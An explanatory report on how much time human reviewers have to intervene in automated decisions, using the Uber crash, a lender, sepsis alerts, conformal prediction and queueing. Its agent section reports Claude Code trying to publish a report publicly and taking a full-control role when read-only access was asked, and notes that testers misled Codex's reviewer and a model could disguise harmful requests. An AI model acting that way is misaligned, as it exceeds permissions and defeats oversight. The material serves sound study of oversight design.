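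On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and footage from its interior camera to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

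| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is playing a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; the system predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert |
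| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The operator received no signal until 5.4 seconds of the 5.6-second time budget had passed. A signal 1.2 seconds before impact would hardly have helped, because the car was then travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. Based on the braking performance the police calculated, it needed about 21 metres to stop, so the operator would have had to brake fully with almost no reaction time.

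Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and keep their hands just above the steering wheel, and the software treated the operator as the main protection in an emergency. An operator watching the road would not have needed the alert and could have had several seconds to respond, whereas this one had only the second after she looked up. The time a person has to intervene therefore can't be measured from the system's data alone, because it depends partly on what that person is doing.

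Uber suppressed the braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. That was a real problem, but the design left the hardest part of the task to the operator without alerting her. The software also discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, which made it harder to predict that she was crossing.

The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators, although it could. After the crash it brought back the second operator and added real-time monitoring of operators' attention. It also changed the software to keep the record of an object's movement and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

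### Minutes in a hospital, days in a benefits office

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort brain scans, moving any scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. A false alarm delays other patients by a few minutes. If the system misses a bleed, the scan stays in its ordinary place and nobody gets an alert. The time to intervene runs out when the delay begins to harm the patient, and the hospital doesn't know when that will be.

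The hospital has to set a cautious time limit based on medical knowledge of the condition. If it requires a radiologist to read every scan within an hour, flagged or not, a bleed the system missed waits an hour at most. This works only because someone reads all the scans. If the hospital let the system dismiss normal-looking scans without a reading, there might be no later chance to catch the same mistake.

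A benefits office may have days to intervene. The EDPS describes a system for assessing welfare claims that should alert an official, and hand over control if necessary, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared or when there is hardship that the documents don't show. The official may spend only 20 minutes on such a file but wait a week for an employer's letter, so the time allowed for her to intervene has to include that week.

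An office can easily waste a long window. If it has 20 days to decide and a file spends 19 of them in a queue, the official has one day left and may be no better off than the lender's reviewer. The window can also close before the official deadline. If a family can't pay its rent on the fifth day, an approval on the twentieth won't fully undo the harm.

The claim also has to reach the official. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will transfer control in unusual situations, because a system without a handover mechanism may register high uncertainty and still carry on. It adds that the time a person needs depends on the judgement involved. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence.

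### Ways to get more time

If the budget does not fit the window, the lender could hold results for longer. Holding every result for two hours would give each reviewer plenty of time, but 1,200 applications would be waiting at any moment instead of 300, and nearly all of them would have correct outputs. Holding only the flagged results would delay far fewer applicants, mostly those whose cases gave some reason for doubt.

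The lender could also make the result provisional. This works well for an approval, because the lender can tell the applicant that it will pay out only after a final check. A provisional refusal is less useful, because the applicant may read "we are likely to refuse your application" and sign for the more expensive loan that afternoon. Making a decision provisional extends the time for a person to intervene only if the people affected can wait for the final one.

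Slowing the system also gives reviewers more time, by shortening the queue. If the lender scored 300 applications an hour instead of 600, each applicant would still get her result 30 minutes after the score, but flagged cases would arrive more slowly and spend less of that time waiting for review. The drawback is a delay for applicants in general, because the day's 6,000 applications would take 20 hours to process instead of 10. A car can slow down with much less disruption, and Regulation 157 allows it to do so while it waits for the driver to take over.

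Reducing the time an intervention takes is often better than extending the time available for it. Neither an earlier signal nor a shorter delay between the override and the message disadvantages applicants.

### What happens when time runs out

However much time reviewers are given, some reviews will not finish, so designers have to decide in advance what the system does by default when time runs out. They have four main options.

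| Default | What happens to the flagged case | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The output takes effect as if nobody had flagged it | The person affected, if the output is wrong |
| Hold | Nothing takes effect until a reviewer acts | Everyone with a flagged case, who must wait, and the deployer, which must clear the backlog |
| Refuse | The loan, payment or request fails, whatever the output was | People whose requests were good |
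| Safe state | The system moves to the least dangerous condition available, such as a stopped car | People who rely on the service, and sometimes those nearby |

When the lender's software flags a refusal, "release" and "refuse" both turn the applicant down. When it flags an approval, releasing it risks the lender's money, and refusing it risks turning away a good customer. A lender that always refuses when the review time runs out therefore protects itself at the applicant's expense.

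Release also hides understaffing. If the lender has too few reviewers, the messages still go out on time, and the only people who suffer are refused applicants who don't know that anyone meant to check their cases. Under a hold, the same shortage causes a visible backlog and complaints to the lender, which can do something about it. This is a good argument for holding refusals. With the budget above, only about 4% of the cases that wait the full ten minutes would need to be held.

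But a hold can have the same effect as a refusal if it lasts too long. An applicant who needs a deposit by Friday can't use an approval that comes on Monday. The lender would have to tell her at 10:30 that a person is still checking, set a second deadline and name someone who must meet it. In a benefits office, an interim payment might be the nearest thing to a safe state, although the public loses the money if the claim is invalid and the office can't recover it.

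### When no person can act in time

Sometimes no realistic budget fits. People then have to do their part before or after the decision, and software has to act during it.

People can set limits before the decision. The Instant Payments Regulation lets customers cap the amount they can send by instant transfer, which limits the loss from a fraud that nobody catches in ten seconds. Such a limit works without anyone watching at the time, but someone must have foreseen the danger, and the limit also blocks legitimate payments above the cap, such as a customer's payment for a car.

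During the decision, software can stop the process automatically. Regulation 157 relies on this when the driver does not respond, and Uber's changes after the crash moved its test cars closer to this approach. An automatic stop depends on an accurate trigger, though. If it stops the process too often, engineers will be tempted to delay or suppress it, as Uber did. Before relying on an automatic stop, the deployer has to decide how many unnecessary stops it can tolerate. That decision should account for the danger of stopping, which is greater on a motorway than in a payment system.

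After the decision, people can compensate those it harmed and change the limits. The lender has less excuse than a bank for relying on these measures, because it chose its 30 minutes and could choose 60, whereas a bank can't extend the ten seconds set by law.

### AI agents and the approval of single actions

The systems discussed so far each produce one output for a person to check. An AI agent instead works in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They cite an international scientific report, which found that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene when something goes wrong.

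If the lender used an agent on the misread application, the agent might fetch the payslip, look up the employer, recalculate the income, update the file, draft a letter and send it. Each action has its own decision window. If the agent carries out an action at once and nobody can undo it, a person has no time to intervene unless the software pauses first. The design in *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) includes such pauses as checkpoints, where the agent waits for permission or further information. It also includes a "behavioral envelope", a set of limits on what the whole application may do.

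A checkpoint holds an action until a person approves it, which is safe but slow. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. Approving them at ten seconds each would take two hours, and ten seconds is not long to judge an unfamiliar command.

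OpenAI now lets a second AI agent review those requests. In the sample, it approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the first agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer also correctly denied about 90% of artificial test cases involving an overeager agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

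### Which actions to stop for

An action should require its own approval if nobody can undo it, if it affects people or systems outside the agent's workspace, or if it gives the agent more power than the task requires. Developers' own lists are similar. OpenAI's *Auto-review* page lists sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security broadly and causing damage that may be irreversible. In the lender's case, sending the letter should require its own approval, but recalculating the income should not, because a reviewer can still correct the calculation before the letter is sent.

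By this standard, few actions need a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and classified only 0.8% of them, such as emailing a customer, as irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the classifying and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so the irreversible share could be much higher in a bank.

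Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on the same Commission forum, gives the example of an agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes it. The post proposes that software check every action and permit it, deny it or send it to a person. In a reply, Remy Wehrung asks why anyone gave the agent all three permissions, and objects that checking everything could turn into permanent suspicion. Henri Sirkkavaara answers that banks already score every transaction and send only a small fraction to staff. Removing the permission to export is the better fix if the task doesn't need it, but checking is still useful for tasks that do.

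### Approving the whole plan

Approving a plan at the start takes a person much less time than approving each step separately, and it shows her how the steps fit together. If "read, export, delete" appears in the plan, she can see a pattern that she would have missed in separate prompts.

A person approving a task can't see what the agent will do if the plan fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another case, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the account. An automatic check blocked both actions. A person could reasonably have approved either task, because the dangerous detail came up later.

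Plan approval therefore works best when it covers only what the plan contains. The agent should have to ask again before using a different destination, a wider permission or an irreversible step that the user did not see. It can also work on a copy and leave the irreversible step until the end, so that the person can inspect the finished result before approving it. For the lender, that would mean one approval of the completed file and letter instead of six along the way.

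### What users do with the choice

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of plans. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. Like the agreement rate at the lender, it is weak evidence on its own, because most requests are probably safe. The second figure doesn't show that people catch more danger in plans, since they may just prefer to do the job another way.

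An experiment by the company is more persuasive. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, but 110 got past both the check and the tester.

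Anthropic was testing its own product, and testers who know that the code isn't theirs have less reason to be careful than someone who could lose a real database. But these limitations don't easily explain the decline during a session, which suggests that every unnecessary request makes the next necessary one less useful. The company made the automatic check the default for many customers in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

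People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In the February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

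Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but part of the rise is almost automatic, since someone who approves every step can refuse at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. People also interrupt for different reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also helps only if it comes before the harmful action. Even a user who watches closely can't stop an email the agent has just sent, though she could stop a long calculation partway through.

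## Choosing which decisions to send for review

Thirty minutes is long enough to review one loan application, but the lender's staff can't review all 6,000 a day that carefully. The software therefore has to flag some outputs for review and let the rest through. It should choose which to flag based on how likely each output is to be wrong and what a review would change.

### When a review is worth its cost

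Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *d* and avoids a loss *L*, so the review gains p·d·L on average. If the output is right, the reviewer may still replace it with a wrong one, which is a *false override*. This happens with probability *f* and causes a loss *M*. The review also costs *c* in any case. The lender should send the case to a reviewer when the gain exceeds the expected harm and the cost:

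p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives a threshold:

p > (f·M + c) / (d·L + f·M)

For the lender, let *d* be 0.7, although detection rates vary widely in practice. Let *L* be €1,000, *f* 0.05, *M* €400 and *c* €5, which pays for about six minutes of a reviewer's time. The threshold is then 25/720, or about 3.5%.

The average application has only a 2% chance of being wrong, so reviewing all of them would do more harm than good. Reviewers would correct 84 of the day's 120 wrong outputs but wrongly override 294 of the 5,880 right ones. This is a serious objection to the Spanish agency's advice that a person should validate every action even at high volume. But it depends on the false override rate, *f*. If *f* were 1% instead of 5%, the threshold would fall to 1.3%, and reviewing everything would do more good than harm if the lender could find the staff.

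*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses a similar calculation with a single error rate for the reviewer. Separate rates for right and wrong outputs are better here because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false override rate affects many applicants.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the lender counts. A wrong refusal might cost the lender only €300 in lost profit, while the applicant pays far more for a loan elsewhere. If *L* is €300, the threshold rises to about 11%, and many more wrong refusals go out without review. Since Article 14 is meant to protect people's fundamental rights, the lender should include the applicant's loss.

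### What the lender's signals catch

Suppose the software flags 5% of outputs for review, or 300 a day, and these include 72 of the 120 wrong ones. Its *signal recall*, the share of wrong outputs that it flags, is 60%. Even a perfect reviewer could not correct the other 48 because she never sees them.

The signals are still much better than chance, since 300 applications picked at random would contain only six wrong outputs. The error rate is about 24% among the flagged outputs, far above the 3.5% threshold, and 0.84% among the 5,700 unflagged ones.

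These are averages, however, and a round figure such as 5% is only a starting point. The lender should decide how many cases to flag by looking at the least suspicious case on the list. If that case still has a 10% chance of being wrong, the lender should flag more than 300 a day. If the last hundred cases each have a 1% chance, it should flag fewer.

### Fixed rules

The simplest signal is a rule written in advance. Many such rules are based on the consequences of an error. In the inequality above, a larger *L* justifies a review at a lower *p*. For an application with the average 2% chance of being wrong, a review is worthwhile if the loss would exceed about €1,760, so the lender could send every application above a certain loan size to a reviewer.

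Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also match oversight to consequences, with bank loans among their examples. They recommend a human in the loop for high- or medium-risk uses and a human on the loop for low-risk uses. This helps an organisation decide whether it needs reviewers, but it assigns one level of oversight to a whole use, so the lender can't use it to choose which 300 of 6,000 applications to flag.

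Other rules look for contradictions in the data. The software flagged the applicant with nine months' pay for review because her payslip and her stated salary disagreed. If the application form had filled in her salary from the same payslip, the two figures would have matched and the software would not have flagged her.

Anyone can read a fixed rule and check whether the software followed it, which helps in an audit. But a rule covers only the problems its author foresaw, and people can learn to get around it. If the lender reviews all loans of €50,000 or more, some applicants will ask for €49,900 to avoid review.

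### Calibrated confidence

Most classifiers produce a probability along with each output, and the lender could flag outputs whose probability is low. The probabilities have to be *calibrated* first, which means that among outputs given a probability of 90%, about 90% are right. With its threshold of 3.5%, the lender would then flag any output with a probability below 96.5%.

A model's raw probabilities are often badly calibrated. Singh and colleagues note that some common models push them towards 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to compare the probabilities with known outcomes on a separate set of cases and fit a correction. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a series of steps, which is more flexible but needs more data.

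Calibration can't correct for wrong input. If someone's pay for nine months is recorded as their pay for a full year, the model may be 95% or 99% confident in a refusal, and that confidence might be justified for a person who really earned that little. Many such errors would hardly affect overall calibration, because they are a small share of all confident outputs.

Even a calibrated probability is an estimate. *Article 14 at runtime* notes that a risk of 0.4 with a range of 0.35 to 0.45 is very different from the same risk with a range of 0.15 to 0.85, and recommends using the range to decide how cautiously to route a case. For a single case, though, the inequality above depends only on the average value of *p*, so a wide range is mainly a reason to gather more evidence about that type of case.

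Language models need different signals, because a written answer doesn't come with a single probability of being right. If the lender used a language model to read payslips, its software could combine the probabilities of the individual words in the answer, or ask the model to state its confidence. It could also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers match. The lender can calibrate any of these signals against payslips that an expert has checked. But word probabilities partly reflect the choice of phrasing, and the model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates any other text. Repeating the question doesn't help if the model misreads the payslip the same way every time.

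### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's rough confidence to produce a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee that the set will include the correct answer in at least a chosen share of cases. When the set contains more than one answer, the software can flag the case for review. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

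Suppose the lender's model gives one probability to approval and another to refusal, adding up to 1, and the system outputs the likelier decision. The lender wants at most 48 wrong outputs in 6,000 to pass unflagged, so the set must contain the right decision in 99.2% of cases. The steps are as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 past applications that played no part in training the model, and ask an expert to decide each one with the full file.
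2. Give each application a score, which is one minus the probability the model assigned to the expert's decision. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of applications and *α* the share of misses allowed. Here, 1,001 × 0.992 rounds up to 993. Suppose the 993rd score is 0.7.
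4. For each new application, keep every decision with a score of 0.7 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.3.

If an application scores 60% for refusal and 40% for approval, the method keeps both decisions, so the software flags the application for review. If it scores 90% for refusal and 10% for approval, the method keeps only refusal and the software doesn't flag it. With only two possible decisions, the method amounts to a confidence cutoff with a guarantee.

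The guarantee comes from the ranking. If the new application comes from the same population as the other 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the order, so the chance that it falls among the first 993 is at least 99.2%. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model will keep both decisions for many applicants. The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes, for example because a recession brings in applicants with different finances.

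### Why average coverage is not enough

The 99.2% is an average over all applicants. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 6,000 applicants changed jobs during the year, and 35 of the 48 unflagged errors concern them. The set then contains the right decision for 96.5% of the job-changers and 99.7% of everyone else, though the average is still 99.2%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this basic score tends to cover hard subgroups too little and easy ones too much.

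Singh and colleagues measured the shortfall by testing conformal prediction on 15 datasets in which one class, such as fraudulent payments or defaulted loans, was less common than the other. With a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 30.5% of cases in the rarer class on average. In the data on credit card default, the figure was 57.7%.

They then calculated a separate threshold for each class, which raised the average for the rarer class to 92.2% and the figure for credit default to 90.3%. This also gave reviewers more work, because the share of cases without a single clear answer rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. At that rate, the lender would have to review about 2,300 applications a day.

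The lender could likewise calculate a separate threshold for job-changers, but only after someone notices that they are a problem. No method can guarantee the same coverage for every kind of applicant without further assumptions.

### Unusual inputs and disagreement between models

A model is more likely to be wrong about an application unlike any it has seen. Singh and colleagues treat an empty set, where neither decision meets its threshold, as a sign of unusual input. That interpretation is doubtful when there are only two decisions and the score comes from their probabilities. An empty set shows that neither probability was high enough. A very unusual application would still get a set with one decision if the model gave that decision a probability of 99%.

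A better method is to check the input itself. The software could measure how far each application is from the most similar past ones and flag it if the distance is greater than for 99% of ordinary applications. Some flagged applications may still have been scored correctly, such as one from a surgeon with three employers. The method would also miss the applicant with nine months' pay, because her misread income looks like any other modest salary.

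The lender could also run a second model and flag every application where the two disagree. If each model were right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 235 applications a day, including nearly 118 of the first model's 120 wrong outputs. Signal recall would be 98%, with fewer flags than the lender has now.

Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they share, and they will probably make the same mistake if both receive the same misread payslip. If they shared 100 of the 120 errors, disagreement could reveal only the other 20, and the signal's recall would fall to 17%. A second model that reads the payslip with different software would therefore be more useful than one with a different design but the same data.

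Comparing variants of a single model takes less compute. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a network that draws its internal weights at random several times and treats widely varying results as a sign of uncertainty. The variants share their training data, so they are even less likely to expose an error in it.

### Learning to defer

All these signals estimate whether the system is wrong, but a review helps only if the reviewer is likely to do better. *Learning to defer* trains the system to account for both its own reliability and the reviewer's. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on a type without pigment. An ordinary confidence signal would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

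In the older approach, *rejection learning*, every case the model passes to a person carries the same penalty. Madras and colleagues replace that penalty with the reviewer's own expected loss on the case. If *s* is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it decides, the loss for each case is

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss

Training reduces the total loss, so the system learns to defer the cases where the reviewer's loss is likely to be lower than its own. Training can also include an extra penalty for each deferral. If the reviewer were equally good on every case, the two approaches would be equivalent.

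Likewise, if a reviewer detects only 30% of errors in the accounts of self-employed applicants, the lender's threshold for sending her those cases rises from 3.5% to 7.8%.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on data about criminal defendants and hospital patients. In one test, they simulated a reviewer who had extra information but reversed 30% of decisions about defendants younger than average or about male patients. The system learned to send the reviewer fewer of those cases and more of the others. Although the reviewer was less accurate overall than the model, the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. But the reviewer was another computer model, whereas real reviewers get tired, change their habits, and may react to a case being flagged for review.

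Mozannar and Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more answer the classifier can choose and finding a *consistent* training loss. As training brings a consistent loss close to its minimum, the system's choices approach the best possible division of cases between model and reviewer.

More recent work adds more experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines the penalty for choosing an expert as the loss from that expert's errors plus a consultation fee, and proves consistency for this case too. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a pool of experts that changes over time, as it would at a lender whose reviewers work in shifts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites related work on question answering with language models and on resistance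 to manipulated inputs. Manipulation matters to a lender because a fraudulent applicant would want to avoid the reviewer best at spotting fraud.

Learning to defer needs a record of how reviewers decide many kinds of cases, including those the software would not normally flag. If reviewers are biased against a group, the system may protect that group by sending fewer of its members' cases to a person. That may reduce errors, but retraining or replacing the reviewers seems better than withdrawing human review from the people they treat badly.

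### Random sampling

Every other signal depends on someone's idea of what an error looks like. A random sample of unflagged cases can turn up errors that nobody expected, and it also lets the lender estimate its signal recall. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can count the 72 wrong outputs among them but have no way of knowing about the other 48.

A 1% sample of the 5,700 unflagged applications each day is 57 applications. Since 0.84% of unflagged applications have wrong outputs, the sample contains about one wrong output every two days. Reviewers with a 70% detection rate would recognise one every three days, so the lender should give these files to an expert for a fuller reading.

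The sample fails the lender's cost test. Its reviews lose about €19 each on average, or €1,080 a day in total, mostly because of the expected harm from false overrides. A second opinion before any override would remove much of that cost. The rest buys information, which the single-case formula does not count.

This information accumulates slowly. After 20 days, the lender would have read 1,140 sampled files and found about ten errors. Even if the expert missed nothing, the 95% confidence interval for signal recall would run from about 44% to 75%. That would rule out a recall of 90%, but it is too wide to detect a fall from 60% to 50%.

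*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) shows that a larger sample isn't always better. In the study, a bank may automatically approve or block a range of payments only if random audits show that the error rate in that range is below a limit. Analysts must review the rest. Deng simulated this on online purchase data, with audit results arriving three days late.

| Payments audited | Payments people had to review, including audits |
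|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, the bank had too little evidence to automate as much as it could. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved.

Delay makes the evidence weaker. Fraud often comes to light only when a customer disputes a payment. In data on cryptocurrency transactions, the share that could be automated fell from 75.3% with immediate results to 42.4% when results arrived seven time steps late. Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee the current error rate unless one assumes a limit on how fast it can change. Delay is less of a problem for the lender, because its expert can judge a file the same day. But if employers start using a new payslip format, last month's sample is poor evidence about current errors.

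### The Epic sepsis model

A poor signal caused problems at hundreds of US hospitals. Epic Systems, a healthcare software company, developed a model that scores patients every 15 minutes on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A high score triggers an alert, which works much like a review signal.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, missing 1,709. Just 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the university's health policy institute, IHPI.

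Doctors already knew about many of those cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts. Hospitals that counted every correct alert as a success would have greatly overestimated how much the model helped.

The researchers also calculated the model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. IHPI attributes the difference mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

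*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the same model produced AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Staff in those hospitals would especially need accurate predictions.

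Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It outperformed the first version at every site.

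The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases, the same recall as the lender's, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results were worse for individual scores, which are closer to what a nurse sees. Sepsis followed within 12 hours of only one in every 21 to 35 high scores. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

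The score threshold needed to reach 60% recall ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff. A lender that buys scoring software with a default threshold for flagging decisions for review could have the same problem. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study.

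### Gaps between groups

A signal can also work well for some groups and badly for others at the same organisation. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines systems that make no decision when their confidence is low. Withholding these decisions generally improves average accuracy on the remaining cases, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups. This happens when a model often makes high-confidence errors about one group, because removing low-confidence decisions then removes other groups' errors but leaves that group's in place.

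For example, suppose 40 of the lender's 120 wrong outputs that day concern applicants who changed jobs, and the software flags 5% of applications in each group.

| | Job-changers | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 40 (4.0%) | 80 (1.6%) |
| Flagged applications | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 5 | 67 |
| Wrong outputs left unflagged | 35 of 950 (3.7%) | 13 of 4,750 (0.3%) |

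The two groups' error rates differ by 2.4 percentage points before any review and by 3.4 points among the unflagged applications, even though both rates have fallen. An auditor who compared only the share of applications flagged would find nothing wrong, since it is 5% for both groups. Signal recall, however, is about 84% for other applicants and only 12.5% for job-changers.

The 2020 paper found that letting a model decline to decide can work well when it is already equally accurate for all groups. Models do not always perform differently across groups in practice. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, apart from those that followed differences in the underlying rate of sepsis.

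The lender could lower the threshold for job-changers, but then more of them would have to wait for a reviewer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), a study of people who used conformal sets as decision aids, describes a similar problem. Equal coverage requires larger sets for groups whose outcomes are harder to predict, and larger sets are less useful to the person deciding. For a loan applicant, a short wait is usually better than a wrong refusal, so the lender should accept the extra reviews unless they cause long delays.

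Under its own rule, the lender should review every job-changer's application, because even the unflagged ones have a 3.7% chance of being decided wrongly, just above the 3.5% threshold. That would add 950 reviews a day for an average gain of about €1.50 each, so fixing how the software reads part-year pay would be a much better use of the money.

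## Getting each case to the right reviewer in time

The lender's software flags about 30 applications an hour. Each has to reach someone who can decide it before the applicant gets her message, so a reviewer should open it within the ten minutes the time budget allows for the queue. Whether that happens depends on how the lender assigns cases and how many reviewers are on duty.

### From the signal to a decision

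When the software flags the refusal of the applicant whose salary was misread, at 10:00, it has to find reviewers who could take her case. They must know how to read a payslip and be allowed to approve a loan of that size on their own, since Article 26 requires both competence and authority. The software should also leave out anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a reviewer who knows the applicant, made an earlier decision on the same file, or gets a bonus that depends on the number of refusals. If every reviewer has such a bonus, the lender has to change it, because no assignment can avoid the conflict.

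When several cases are waiting, the software has to put them in order. The lender's cases all have the same 30-minute window, so sorting them by time left puts them in order of arrival. Suppose instead that an office with mixed deadlines has one free reviewer and two cases, one with 9 minutes of review time left and the other with 25. Under the exponential model from the time budget, if she opens the urgent case first, she has a 78% chance of finishing it and a 96% chance of finishing the other. If she reverses the order, the chances are 44% for the urgent case and 98% for the other. She should start with the urgent case unless reviewing the other would prevent about 14 times as much harm. If both had 9 minutes left, she should start with the one where an error would do more harm.

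Once a reviewer is chosen, the software should ask her to accept the case within a minute or so and offer it to a colleague if she doesn't. An email is not enough, because nobody can tell whether she has seen it. Accepting also puts one person's name on the case, so two reviewers can't each leave it to the other.

AI agents have no common protocol for this handover. Luo and Leon-Garcia write that such a protocol would have to define how the process pauses, what the reviewer sees, what form the reviewer's decision takes and how the process resumes. They mention one proposal, Agent-to-Human, but say such efforts are still at an early stage.

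If nobody has opened the case by 10:10, the software should escalate it to a team leader. Gaube and colleagues' hospital example includes a similar channel between front-line and senior radiologists, along with time set aside for reviewing AI outputs. That time is as important as the channel, because a case escalated to a team leader who is busy all morning will just wait again. If there is still no decision at 10:29, an override can no longer reach the message program in time, and the default on expiry applies.

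### How many reviewers the lender needs

A review takes six minutes on average, so one reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour. Three reviewers are too few for the 30 cases that arrive each hour, even though their capacity matches that rate, because cases arrive irregularly and reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet spell to clear cases in a busy one. By the end of a ten-hour day, more than 15 cases would be waiting on average, and a new case would wait over half an hour, longer than the decision window. If the day never ended, the queue would grow without limit.

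For larger teams, the lender can use the Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. It makes the following assumptions:

- cases arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate;
- review times follow an exponential distribution;
- all reviewers are equally fast and take cases from one queue in order of arrival;
- no case leaves the queue until a reviewer opens it.

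Let *n* be the number of reviewers and *a* the load, which is 30 arrivals an hour divided by 10 reviews an hour, or 3. Then calculate

B = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

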